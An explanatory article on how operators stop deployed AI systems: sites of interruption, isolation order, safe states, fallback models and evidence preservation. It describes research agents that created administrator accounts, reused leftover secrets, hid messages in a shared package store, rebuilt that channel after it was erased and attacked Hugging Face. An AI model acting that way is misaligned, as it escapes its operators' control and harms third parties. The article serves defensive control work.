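# Shutting down a deployed AI system: controlled isolation, hard power cuts and restarting afterwards

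## What a deployed AI system is made of, and where it can be stopped

A deployed AI system is a model together with the programs, credentials, tools and machines through which it acts. Stopping one means ending its activity while it is running, as distinct from deciding not to build or release it. Broadly, operators can either take away the system's permissions, its connections and the model's output in a chosen order while the machines stay on, or cut the electricity. Public debate tends to call either one a "kill switch". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the switch two American congressmen proposed in July 2026 would require a company to disable or throttle a number of technical processes, and would not be a physical switch. Which processes those are, and what the remaining ones do in the meantime, depends on the parts of the system and on who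 runs them.

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order, pays it through the company's bank and records the payment in the accounts. The agent is built around a model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Software called an inference engine loads the weights and runs the model on processors, turning the text of the invoice into further text. The company probably owns neither the weights nor the engine, and instead sends requests over a network to the model's developer or to a cloud operator that serves the model.

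The company itself runs a program that fetches invoices, passes their text to the model and carries out the instructions that the model returns. The program holds credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open the mailbox, the bank account and the accounting system. The operations it can perform on the model's behalf are called tools. For example, one tool looks up a purchase order and another creates a payment. An orchestrator, which is software that starts, places, monitors and restarts programs across many machines, keeps several replicas (identical copies) of the program running so that suppliers still get paid when one machine fails. All of this depends on the network, the processors and the power supply, which are usually spread across more than one building.

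The model's side also has orchestration software, and a fault in it can disrupt public products. On July 9, 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a cluster of machines that managed other workloads, according to its report *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). The cluster mainly managed low-priority work, but it also managed some of the inference behind public products. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had more errors for about 35 minutes. An operator who uses the orchestrator to stop one misbehaving job could disrupt unrelated jobs in the same way.

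### From output to action

Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The invoice agent therefore works in a loop. The program sends the model the invoice, a list of tools and the input format for each tool. The model outputs a structured request containing the name of the payment tool, an amount and an account number. The program extracts these values, calls the bank, and sends the bank's response back to the model with the whole conversation so far. The loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool request. The process is the same for customers who use the models through Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes the model as requesting that the customer run the tool.

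The legal scholar Oren Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and that whether the email goes out depends on the program that holds the account. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect until a program executes it. Because that program is conventional software, revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

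The separation between model and program gives operators places to intervene only where the program's permissions are narrower than the operators' own. If the company has also given its agent an administrator's key and a tool for running arbitrary commands, the model's output could reach the controls that should stop the system, and the program would execute that output like any other. Perez therefore requires a stop to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

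Two features of the loop affect how it can be interrupted. First, a single response from the model can contain several tool requests, so a stop just after the response can leave the program with requests still to carry out. Second, although the customer's own program runs most of the tools, Anthropic runs some, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request from the customer may set off several searches there before any response comes back. If the invoice agent checks a supplier's website this way, the company can leave the search tool out of its next request, but Anthropic controls the searches already under way.

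### The six sites of interruption

Perez counts at least six places where someone can stop a running agentic system. Different firms usually operate the program's servers and the model's servers, and other firms may also be involved, so the company with the invoice agent will not control all six places.

One place to stop the system is the model itself, where the provider can stop new output from being generated. The agent then receives no new instructions, but the program may still carry out those it already has. If the last response contained three payment requests, three payments can go out. OpenAI has built this kind of stop for its research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between deciding to stop a job and the end of its model output. The job's own code keeps running, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) points out,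 and can keep sending requests, which the inference engine refuses.

The deployer, here the company that pays the invoices, typically controls the interfaces to tools and services. It can revoke the key to the bank account and leave the system's other access in place. But the program may then retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. For example, an agent that can still send email could ask a clerk in the accounts department to make the payment by hand.

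The deployer, or the cloud operator it rents machines from, can also shut down the server the program runs on. This stops that copy of the program, but everyone else can still call the model. The program can also restart on another machine, and orchestrators are designed to make this happen.

The model's servers are on the other side of the network, under the model provider's control. If they stop responding, the program keeps running, and the tool calls it has made have already been issued. In Perez's scheme, cutting off the servers differs little from cutting off the model itself, since either ends the output. The practical difference is probably how much is affected. A provider can refuse output to a single account or job, but taking the servers down ends the service for every customer who depends on them.

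The next layer is the compute hardware, the specialised processors that the model's servers run on. A chip maker or a regulator can withhold these processors, but export controls only govern their acquisition, so a chip that is already installed keeps working. Perez cites proposals for processors that would stop unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Some people in the industry also want controls at this level. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called in a keynote for kill switches built into AI clusters because present safety software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". Ho wanted hardware that would guarantee this, but he did not claim that the assumption was already false.

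The last of the six is the power supply, which a utility or a data centre controls. Cutting it is the most complete way to stop the machines on that supply, but it stops only the local execution environment, in Perez's phrase, and it may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened. If the company cuts the power in its own server room, the model keeps running in the provider's data centre, and so does any replica of the program in a second building.

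The list is not exhaustive. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that their testers intended to keep apart found a way to communicate through a shared repository of software components, which the agents had permission to read but not to change. Perez treats that channel between agents as another place where a system can be interrupted. A company whose purchasing agent and invoice agent pass messages through a common folder also has such a place, and may not have thought of it as one.

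Perez also warns against treating the numbering of the sites, which runs from the model down to the power supply, as a shutdown sequence. That order would be a poor one for the invoice agent, because a company that started by having the provider end the model's output would leave the bank key valid while the program worked through the three payments it already had.

### Kinds of stop

In controlled isolation, operators remove a running system's permissions, connections and model output in an order they choose, while its machines stay powered. They act on the interfaces, the model's output and the network between the parts. They can get the order wrong. If the company revokes the agent's login to the accounting system a minute before its key to the bank, the agent can pay suppliers during that minute without entering the payments in the accounts. Revoking the bank key first prevents this.

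A graceful shutdown happens on the server that runs the program or on the model's servers. An operator or an orchestrator tells the software to finish, save its state and exit. The program's code sets the order of these steps and determines whether it completes the current invoice, which files it closes and what it records before exiting. The operator mainly chooses the grace period, which is the time between telling the program to exit and forcing it to. A graceful shutdown depends on the program behaving as its developers intended, so it is a weak choice when the program itself has gone wrong.

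In a hard power cut, someone immediately removes electrical power at the supply, without warning the software. Any order in which the machines stop depends only on which circuits feed them. Engineers of industrial machinery similarly distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before removing power.

Operators can combine isolation with graceful shutdown, and often one leads into the other. For example, they may revoke the bank key, then let the program save its files and exit before they switch off the server.

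### What a stop touches

Each kind of stop has consequences for three things: volatile state, persistent state and external effects. Volatile state is data that vanishes when power is lost, such as the contents of memory. In the invoice agent, this includes the conversation with the model, which the program has to resend in full on every round of the loop. Unless the program saves this conversation, the company may have no other copy. Persistent state is data that survives a loss of power, such as files, databases and the stored model weights. External effects are changes that the system has already made in the world or on other systems, and stopping it at any site does not reverse them. Examples are a payment that the bank has accepted and an email that a supplier has received. Perez includes changes to other systems that the deployer itself owns, so the agent's entries in the company's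 accounts also count.

Suppose the model's last response contained three payment requests, and someone stops the system while the program is carrying them out. The bank has accepted the first payment, and the program has the confirmation in memory but has not yet written the payment to the log on its own disk. It has not yet sent the other two requests.

| Kind of stop | Volatile state | Persistent state | External effects |
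|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled isolation, starting with the bank key | Stays in memory, where staff can still read the confirmation | The program can still write the missing line into its log | The first payment stands; the bank refuses the other two |
| Graceful shutdown | Disappears when the program exits, after the program has saved what its authors provided for | The log receives its missing line | The first payment stands; the other two may still go out during the grace period |
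| Hard power cut at the program's server | Vanishes at once, confirmation included | The log lacks the line, or holds a fragment of it | The first payment stands; the other two never leave the server |

The first payment stands in every row, but the company doesn't always have a correct record of it. After the power cut, the money has left the account while the agent's log still shows the invoice as unpaid, so a program that later resumes from that log could pay the supplier twice. The graceful shutdown keeps the record correct but may let two more payments go out. This is a bad tradeoff if those payments are fraudulent, though not if they are ordinary bills.

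The methods therefore differ in how soon they stop the harm, what they damage, and whether the system can return afterwards. Few methods stop a machine faster than cutting its power, but any machines the cut doesn't reach keep running. Revoking the bank key ends payments through that key as soon as the bank refuses it, even though every part of the agent is still running. A graceful shutdown may take the whole grace period.

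The damage from a stop depends mostly on what was in memory and half-written when it happened. A power cut therefore does the most damage, while isolation can do little if the operators cut connections in a sensible order. Stopping the system can also harm people or equipment that depend on it.

People can easily overlook whether a stopped system can return, because it looks the same whether or not something is about to start it again. An isolated agent is still running and may find another way to do its task. After a shutdown or a power cut, an orchestrator on a machine that still has power may start a new replica without anyone deciding that it should. None of the three methods deletes the weights or the program from storage, so the company also has to control which people and software may start the agent again.

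## Safe states: when stopping abruptly is itself dangerous

Stopping the invoice agent delays payments to suppliers and does little else. But some systems protect people only while they have power, so switching off a reactor's cooling pump or a patient's ventilator creates danger. Safety engineers therefore ask what state a machine should end up in before they ask how to stop it.

In a safe state, the system and what depends on it cause no unacceptable harm, and they can stay that way for as long as needed. IADC's *Safe State*, an entry in the oil-drilling industry's lexicon, reproduces the definition from an ISO technical report: "state of the process when safety is achieved". This is nearly circular, but the accompanying notes are more useful. A process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one. Some safe states exist only while something continuously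 controls the process, as with an aircraft in flight. A state that is safe with respect to one hazard can also make another hazard more likely.

Whether a machine is safe with its power off depends on what it was doing, who relied on it and how long it can stay off. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary distinguishes a safe state, which a plant can maintain for a long time, from a controlled state, which only has to last until the operators can reach a safe one. By analogy, a hospital running on its emergency generators is in a controlled state, because the fuel will run out.

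### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping (its wording is reproduced in a manual from the motor maker JVL). A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators, the motors and other parts that move things. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered until they have brought the machine to rest in a controlled way, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies the scheme to a robot arm. In a category 2 stop, the arm keeps to its planned path as it halts, and its drives stay powered.

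ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery*, allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergencies, with the choice between them based on a risk assessment. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Category 2 is presumably ruled out for emergencies because it leaves the motors powered, so a controller fault could set the machine moving again. A later edition of the standard, ISO (2015), exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

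A hard power cut to an AI system looks like category 0, and a graceful shutdown followed by switching off the server looks like category 1. The categories concern power to the actuators, not to the computer that controls them. The invoice agent's nearest equivalent to a motor is its key to the bank, so revoking the key corresponds to cutting a motor's power. Controlled isolation leaves the computers on, but it resembles category 2, which is ruled out for emergencies, only if the agent still has some way to act.

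### Machines that are dangerous to stop

A stationary escalator is safe enough to use as a staircase, but riders can get hurt while it is stopping. Perez describes two ways of stopping one. Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders would not pitch forward. The emergency button stops the steps immediately. The authority at first avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters would use them to make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

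Leaving an escalator running can be far worse than stopping it abruptly. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. An escalator therefore needs an abrupt stop as well as a gradual one, and the abrupt stop is right when someone is already being harmed.

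In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Some reactions give off heat, which cooling water carries away from the vessel. Cutting power to the whole unit stops both the feed of raw material and the cooling, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature and pressure may rise until the vessel releases its contents. It is safer to stop the feed first and keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down.

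Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Engineers design the sequence in advance and spread the protection over several layers. An operator responds to an alarm first. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to its safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment back up the automatic system. American law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the necessary workers stay to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner". After a refinery fire in 2012, California also required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

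Inserting control rods can stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the products of fission continue to decay. This decay heat is about 6 to 7 percent of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown, and around half a percent a day later. In a reactor of about 2,400 megawatts thermal, half a percent is 12 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 15 tonnes of water an hour. The IAEA therefore lists safe shutdown and the removal of residual heat as separate functions of a reactor's safety systems.

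A reactor that has just shut down is at best in a controlled state, and it needs working cooling to reach a safe one. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan while three of its six reactors were running. All three shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The reactors lost cooling, and over the next few days all three cores melted, although their chain reactions had ended before the tsunami arrived.

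Driverless cars show the same problem at the scale of a city. On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, but Waymo's robotaxis still had power. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before choosing what to do. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that cars stalled in intersections, blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles.

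Stopping may have been reasonable for each car alone, but a street full of stationary cars was not a safe state for the city. In the standard for automated driving, the term for a car's safe state is "minimal risk condition". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the term needs a minimum requirement, so that a car would not meet it merely by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and clearing such a jam could require freeing the cars in a particular order.

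Waymo suspended its service shortly after 7 that evening, according to Mission Local (2025). The company told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. This was much closer to a category 1 stop. To reduce dangerous stops, Waymo also began giving its cars more information about power outages, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively.

### De-energise to trip

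Engineers can design a system so that losing power moves it towards its safe state. For example, a fuel valve can have a spring that pushes it shut and an electromagnet that holds it open, so a blackout closes the valve. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip", a trip being an automatic shutdown. If the valve instead has a motor that needs power to close it, a blackout leaves the fuel flowing. Perez notes that de-energise to trip is the dominant practice in process plants, although the industry's safety standard does not require it.

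The danger of a power cut therefore depends partly on design. No reactor design eliminates decay heat, but engineers can reduce the amount of equipment that needs power to deal with it by relying on what the IAEA calls passive components, such as pipes and heat exchangers, which work without a power supply or moving parts.

Designers must also decide which hazard the trip should guard against. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure drops them in and ends the chain reaction. But the same power failure also stops electric cooling pumps. Unit 1 at Fukushima had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. When the flood cut off control power, the plant's logic signalled the condenser's isolation valves to close, as it would after a burst pipe. Closing them is the safe response to a leak, but it was wrong here because the reactor was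 losing its other cooling.

False alarms are another problem, because a loose wire can shut down a plant that trips on loss of signal. The ISO report's notes advise designers to limit how often a safety function trips for no reason when its safe state increases another risk. Waymo's confirmation checks seem to have had this weakness. Waiting for an answer is cautious on an ordinary day, but in a blackout, cars waiting for answers that didn't come helped to block the streets.

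Software developers can build something similar. If the invoice agent's bank key expires every ten minutes unless a separate program renews it, any failure of that program, including a power cut, soon stops the payments. A permanent key would stay valid. Expiry suits an agent that pays bills, because late payment does little harm. It would suit an agent that adjusts patients' medication much less well, unless a nurse or a simpler device took over the moment the key expired.

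### What counts as safe for an AI system

The EU's AI Act requires that operators be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but does not define the term. A single definition would be hard to write because which state is safe depends on what the system does.

Off is a safe state for a chatbot that answers cooking questions, but less clearly so for a companion chatbot whose user has just written about suicide. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have required operators to silence such a chatbot after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, and to keep it silent until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. Whether that is safe would depend on how soon the moderator responded.

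Stopping a coding agent halfway through a task can leave a system in an unsafe state, even if the states before and after the task are both safe. Suppose the agent is moving a shop's customer records from an old database to a new one, and someone stops it when half of them have moved. Even if every record is intact, the shop's website reads from only one of the databases and cannot find half the customers. During the migration, the shop could show a maintenance page, an intermediate safe state that loses sales but avoids confusing customers. If operators stop the agent for an ordinary reason, they can let it finish or undo the current batch. If they no longer trust it, they should not rely on it to clean up. They need a conventional program for reversing the migration, written and tested before the agent started.

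When an agent that allocates electricity is stopped, something else must take over immediately, because supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that diverts power to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restore the water right away, because the plants take days to regain their capacity. The physical part of this scenario has a precedent in early September 2026, when a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Freezing the agent's last allocation would be the worst choice, because it would leave the plants without power. A better safe state would be a fixed schedule that gives water supply high priority and that a simple controller or control-room staff can apply at once.

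When hospitals rely on an AI service, whether it can be stopped safely depends mostly on the hospitals. If a model sorts incoming patients by urgency, its provider can shut it down correctly and still leave an emergency department without a way to decide whom to treat first. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going during an AI-related interruption. Each sector would define its own minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients or maintain water supplies. He finds no existing continuity law that requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI.

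### Falling back on a weaker model

Another model could provide that minimum for many services. Operators who shut down a model they no longer trust would send its requests to a weaker one they trust more, perhaps its predecessor, until they had found and fixed the fault. Where no model would do, they would switch to ordinary software or to staff. The main advantage is that having a fallback makes it easier to decide to stop the model, because an operator who expects a shutdown to harm patients will hesitate and may act too late.

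According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill of July 2026, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring certain measures, including moving an operation "to a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary would have to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Developers can already redirect some requests while the main model keeps running. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Replacing the main model entirely is harder, and there may be little time to do it. Three days after the release, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all users. According to the headline of an Axios report cited by Perez, the company had a 90-minute deadline. Worldwide access did not return until July 1. A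 hospital that had built its triage on Fable 5 would have needed a substitute within hours and would have had to use it for nearly three weeks.

A fallback is unlikely to be ready in that time without preparation. Staff would have to adapt their instructions and tools to the weaker model and test them beforehand, and the provider would need enough processors to run it for everyone. Load is easy to underestimate. By Waymo's account, its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages but backed up when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. A fallback that works in one hospital's test could similarly be overloaded when every hospital switches to it at once.

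It is harder to say whether an older, weaker model would be sufficient. Organisations use the stronger model because it does something the weaker one cannot, and over time they may rearrange their work around that difference. The weaker model might then be unable to supply even the minimum. Staff can lose skills too. Nurses who have not triaged patients by hand for two years will probably be slow at it. Perez's defined minimum helps because the substitute doesn't have to match what it replaces, but only a drill with the main model switched off would show whether a hospital can reach that minimum. A weaker model may also make more mistakes, so for some tasks a smaller service run by people would be safer than a full service run by a poor model.

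Finally, the fallback has to be independent of the fault. Fukushima had spare generators, but the tsunami that threatened the reactors also flooded the generators. An earlier model from the same developer probably runs in the same data centres under the same orchestrator, and if it takes over an agent's work, it inherits the agent's keys and tools. If operators stopped the agent because a key was stolen, changing the model achieves nothing. A weaker model that takes over in the middle of a task would also read everything its predecessor wrote, along with any malicious instructions an attacker had hidden in an invoice. Operators would have to restart the task from records they trust.

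An attacker or a capable agent could also target the fallback directly. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A hospital should therefore keep its fallback's instructions and activation switch where the main model's program has no permission to change them.

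## Controlled isolation: cutting a running system off step by step

With a fallback ready, operators can isolate the main system by cutting six things: the model's output, credentials, tools, outgoing network connections, links to other agents, and queued work. These cuts take effect at different speeds, and each leaves something running.

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect agents from the infrastructure that runs their model.

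### The model's output

The best-documented way to stop a model's output is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on November 9, 2026. It governs the company's own research jobs, such as training runs, evaluations and data processing.

When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the job involves agents, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The code attaches the identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, and the engine checks with Control Room before it generates anything. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier, and the engines reject the job's requests. One instruction covers every model the job uses, according to the technology site CIOL.

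According to The Indian Express, OpenAI attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache and is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The cache stores recent permissions so that the engines don't have to check with Control Room each time. An engine presumably keeps serving a stopped job until its cached permission expires. In 35 seconds, an agent that completes a loop every five seconds could complete seven more.

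Stopping a response that a model is already generating can be harder than blocking the next request. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, described cancelling a long request to a GPT-4.1 model within a second of sending it. The service listed the request as cancelled, then a few minutes later as completed. This is one user's report, and the cause may have been an ordinary bug, but an operator who trusted the first status would have wrongly believed that the response had been stopped.

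OpenAI built the stop into the inference engines rather than the code of each research job. It did so because many teams write the job code and change it often, whereas the engines have a small number of uniform code paths (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A job with a bug can fail to exit when instructed, but it cannot get output from an engine that has stopped serving it. However, a script that the model wrote before the stop can still finish running.

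If Control Room itself goes down, the engines reject all requests until it returns. This design is fail-closed, meaning that a fault in the control mechanism stops the activity instead of letting it continue, as when a fuel valve springs shut in a blackout. The drawback is that one faulty service can halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI can probably accept this because a late experiment seldom hurts anyone, but a hospital could not run its triage this way without a fallback.

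Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that customers reach over the network. OpenAI says these run on more centralised infrastructure, where it can already take a model offline. At the time of the announcement, the fail-closed mechanism covered research on frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

The performance figures come only from OpenAI. CIOL points out that the company has not published independent test results, an outside assessment of whether a job could bypass the check, or figures on how often it has used Control Room and how often a false alert stopped a job.

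The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automated system gives the instruction. In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions on its training environment. According to CIOL, a monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert. The company blamed confusion over whether the monitoring system should have ended the job automatically.

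A faster switch would have shortened only the last step of that response. Connecting the monitors directly to Control Room should help more, because a monitor can now trigger a stop without waiting for a person. This works only if the monitor, itself an AI model, detects the problem and rates it as severe enough.

### Credentials and tools

Revoking a credential takes effect when the service that accepts it next checks it. A bank that checks the key for every payment will refuse the next one. Other services issue a token that is valid for an hour, for example, and accept it for that hour without checking for revocation. Some check a password only at login, so a session the agent has already opened stays open. The NCSC counts such sessions among an agent's credentials and advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime.

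Operators can also keep the credentials away from the agent. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and outside services, can add the bank key to each request. The agent then has no key to copy, and staff can end its access at the proxy without waiting for the bank.

Operators can revoke only the credentials they know about. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Revoking only the credentials OpenAI had issued would have left those accounts open. Agents had also recovered secret material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to generate new administrator credentials. In such cases, staff have to replace the underlying secret, because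 agents can otherwise keep replacing the credentials that staff revoke.

Shared credentials also make isolation harder. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for an internal store of software packages, so the company could not revoke it for one job without disrupting the others. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the finance director, cutting off the agent also locks out the director, so staff may hesitate to do it.

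Tools are quick to remove. The company can leave the payment tool off the list it sends to the model, or it can make the program reject all payment requests. Leaving the tool off the list is unreliable on its own, because the earlier conversation still mentions it. The model may request the tool again, and a carelessly written program would carry out the request.

Neither method stops an operation that has already begun. A tool that runs commands on a computer can start another program that keeps running after the tool returns its result. OpenAI's responders found six sets of running programs that models had created, and had to terminate them separately.

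### The network and the links between agents

Blocking outgoing traffic helps close routes that nobody thought to list as tools. The NCSC advises denying connections by default and allowing only those the task needs. Where a fixed list does not give enough control, a proxy can hold each unusual request until a person approves it. Turner describes a four-level scale of network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external access, where the model runs locally. An agent that uses a model in another firm's data centre cannot reach the strictest level because it needs at least one outside connection.

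A new firewall rule can take effect within seconds, but depending on the firewall's configuration, it may apply only to new connections. A long transfer already under way then continues until someone closes its connection. The rule can also lock out staff who manage the machine over the same network, so they need a separate management connection.

Blocking a system's network access does not remove data it has already sent elsewhere. During the July incident, agents stored files and credentials in an account on an outside platform and used an application on another company's cloud as a base. When OpenAI cut off outgoing traffic on July 20, the files on the outside platform remained, and OpenAI had to arrange separately to preserve and remove them.

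Agents that share a task often exchange messages through a channel their operators provide. Operators can close this channel immediately, but each agent keeps what it has already received, including instructions from other agents. An agent waiting for a reply may then stall or continue without one.

Improvised channels are harder to close because someone has to find them first. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, investigated the July incident with the safety organisation Redwood Research. The roughly 1,200 agents involved sent more than 70,000 messages and files during the period they investigated, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

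The agents had been exchanging messages through the package store since May. OpenAI's security team took the store offline on July 5 for reasons unrelated to the messages, and rebuilding it happened to erase them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt store by July 8. On July 20, responders disabled 311 sections of the store that had carried messages. They then blocked the research environment's access to the store and later removed the store from that environment.

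The NCSC's advice on breaking links covers the connection between agents and their model, not the links between agents. Cutting that connection would still have ended the July conversation, because agents write no messages without the model's output. But the existing messages would have remained, and any agent started later could have read them.

### Queued work

A queue can hold work that will start after everyone believes the system has stopped. *Cancel a job*, a customer help page from the software company Galtea, explains that cancelling a queued job removes it, so it never runs. If the job has already started, the program running it receives a signal and stops handing out further work the next time it checks for one. Anything the job has already created remains. Like a graceful shutdown, cancelling a running job therefore works only if the program checks for the signal and acts on it.

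Some queues belong to other organisations. Suppose the invoice agent has asked the bank to make 40 payments on Friday. If the company revokes the agent's key on Wednesday, the bank will probably still make all 40, because it accepted the instructions while the key was valid. Someone has to call the bank and cancel them. Scheduled emails and timed tasks in cloud services may also run after the key is revoked, and an operator can find them quickly only if the company has kept a list of where its agent can schedule work.

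### Choosing the order

The order of the steps depends on whether the operators still trust the system. If the invoice agent has an ordinary fault, such as misreading dates, a slow shutdown does little harm, so staff can stop new invoices from entering the queue, let the current payment finish and then revoke the key.

If staff suspect fraud or sabotage, it is better to revoke the bank key and stop the model's output at nearly the same moment, because a slow sequence gives the agent time to react. If they revoke the key first, the model may look for another way to pay, and if they stop the output first, the program can still send the payments it already has. If the output can take 35 seconds to stop, staff should give the stop instruction and then revoke the key immediately, without waiting for the output to end.

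If staff have written a script beforehand, they can then stop queued payments and cut the network and the links to other agents within the same minute. The connection that carries the agent's logs to another machine should probably close last, provided it can carry nothing else, so that staff can see what the agent did while they made the other cuts.

### Why responders leave the power on

Investigators of computer break-ins usually disconnect a machine before they consider switching it off, because switching it off could erase evidence held only in its memory. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advises in its guide to ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment) that responders power down only machines they cannot disconnect from the network.

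Memory can show which programs are running, which connections they have open and which keys they have unlocked. For an AI agent, it may also hold the conversation with the model, which is often the best record of what the agent was trying to do. That conversation may include, for example, an invoice with hidden instructions that made the agent act against its owner's interests. Without it, an investigator has only a list of payments and has to guess why the agent made them.

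Leaving the machine on is also risky, because a program that is still running can overwrite or delete the same evidence. If the agent runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one), staff can often avoid most of that risk by pausing the virtual machine and copying its memory to a file. On a physical machine, they may have to accept losing some evidence.

Good logging makes the choice easier. The NCSC recommends recording agents' transcripts together with network traffic and access logs, making them available almost immediately, and storing them so that nobody can alter them. If the invoice agent's program sends each round of its conversation to such a store, a power cut destroys at most the last round or so, which weakens the case for keeping a dangerous machine on.

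The July investigation shows why preserved records matter. When OpenAI took its package store offline on July 5, it kept the contents. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the agents' outside account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident because that account and the network name of OpenAI's package store also appeared in Hugging Face's findings. These records were in storage, not in memory, so the case supports preserving evidence in general more than keeping the power on.

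### When isolation exists only on paper

The main objection to controlled isolation is that operators may think a system is isolated when it is not. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", and the AI publication Transformer found it worrying that the models breached it so easily. Operators can see that a machine is off after they cut its power, but a network setting can show that traffic is blocked when some is still getting through.

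OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Heavy traffic from the agents brought down the package store on July 4. The responders who investigated the next day found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, by July 6, had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Agents were on the public internet again on July 8.

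This makes the incident stronger evidence against isolation than a simple breakout would be. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI's staff responded to an emergency with several of the cuts described in this section, and the repaired isolation lasted about a day after the evaluations resumed. If only the original test environment had failed, one could argue that operators take more care in an emergency than with a standing arrangement.

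The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it described an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

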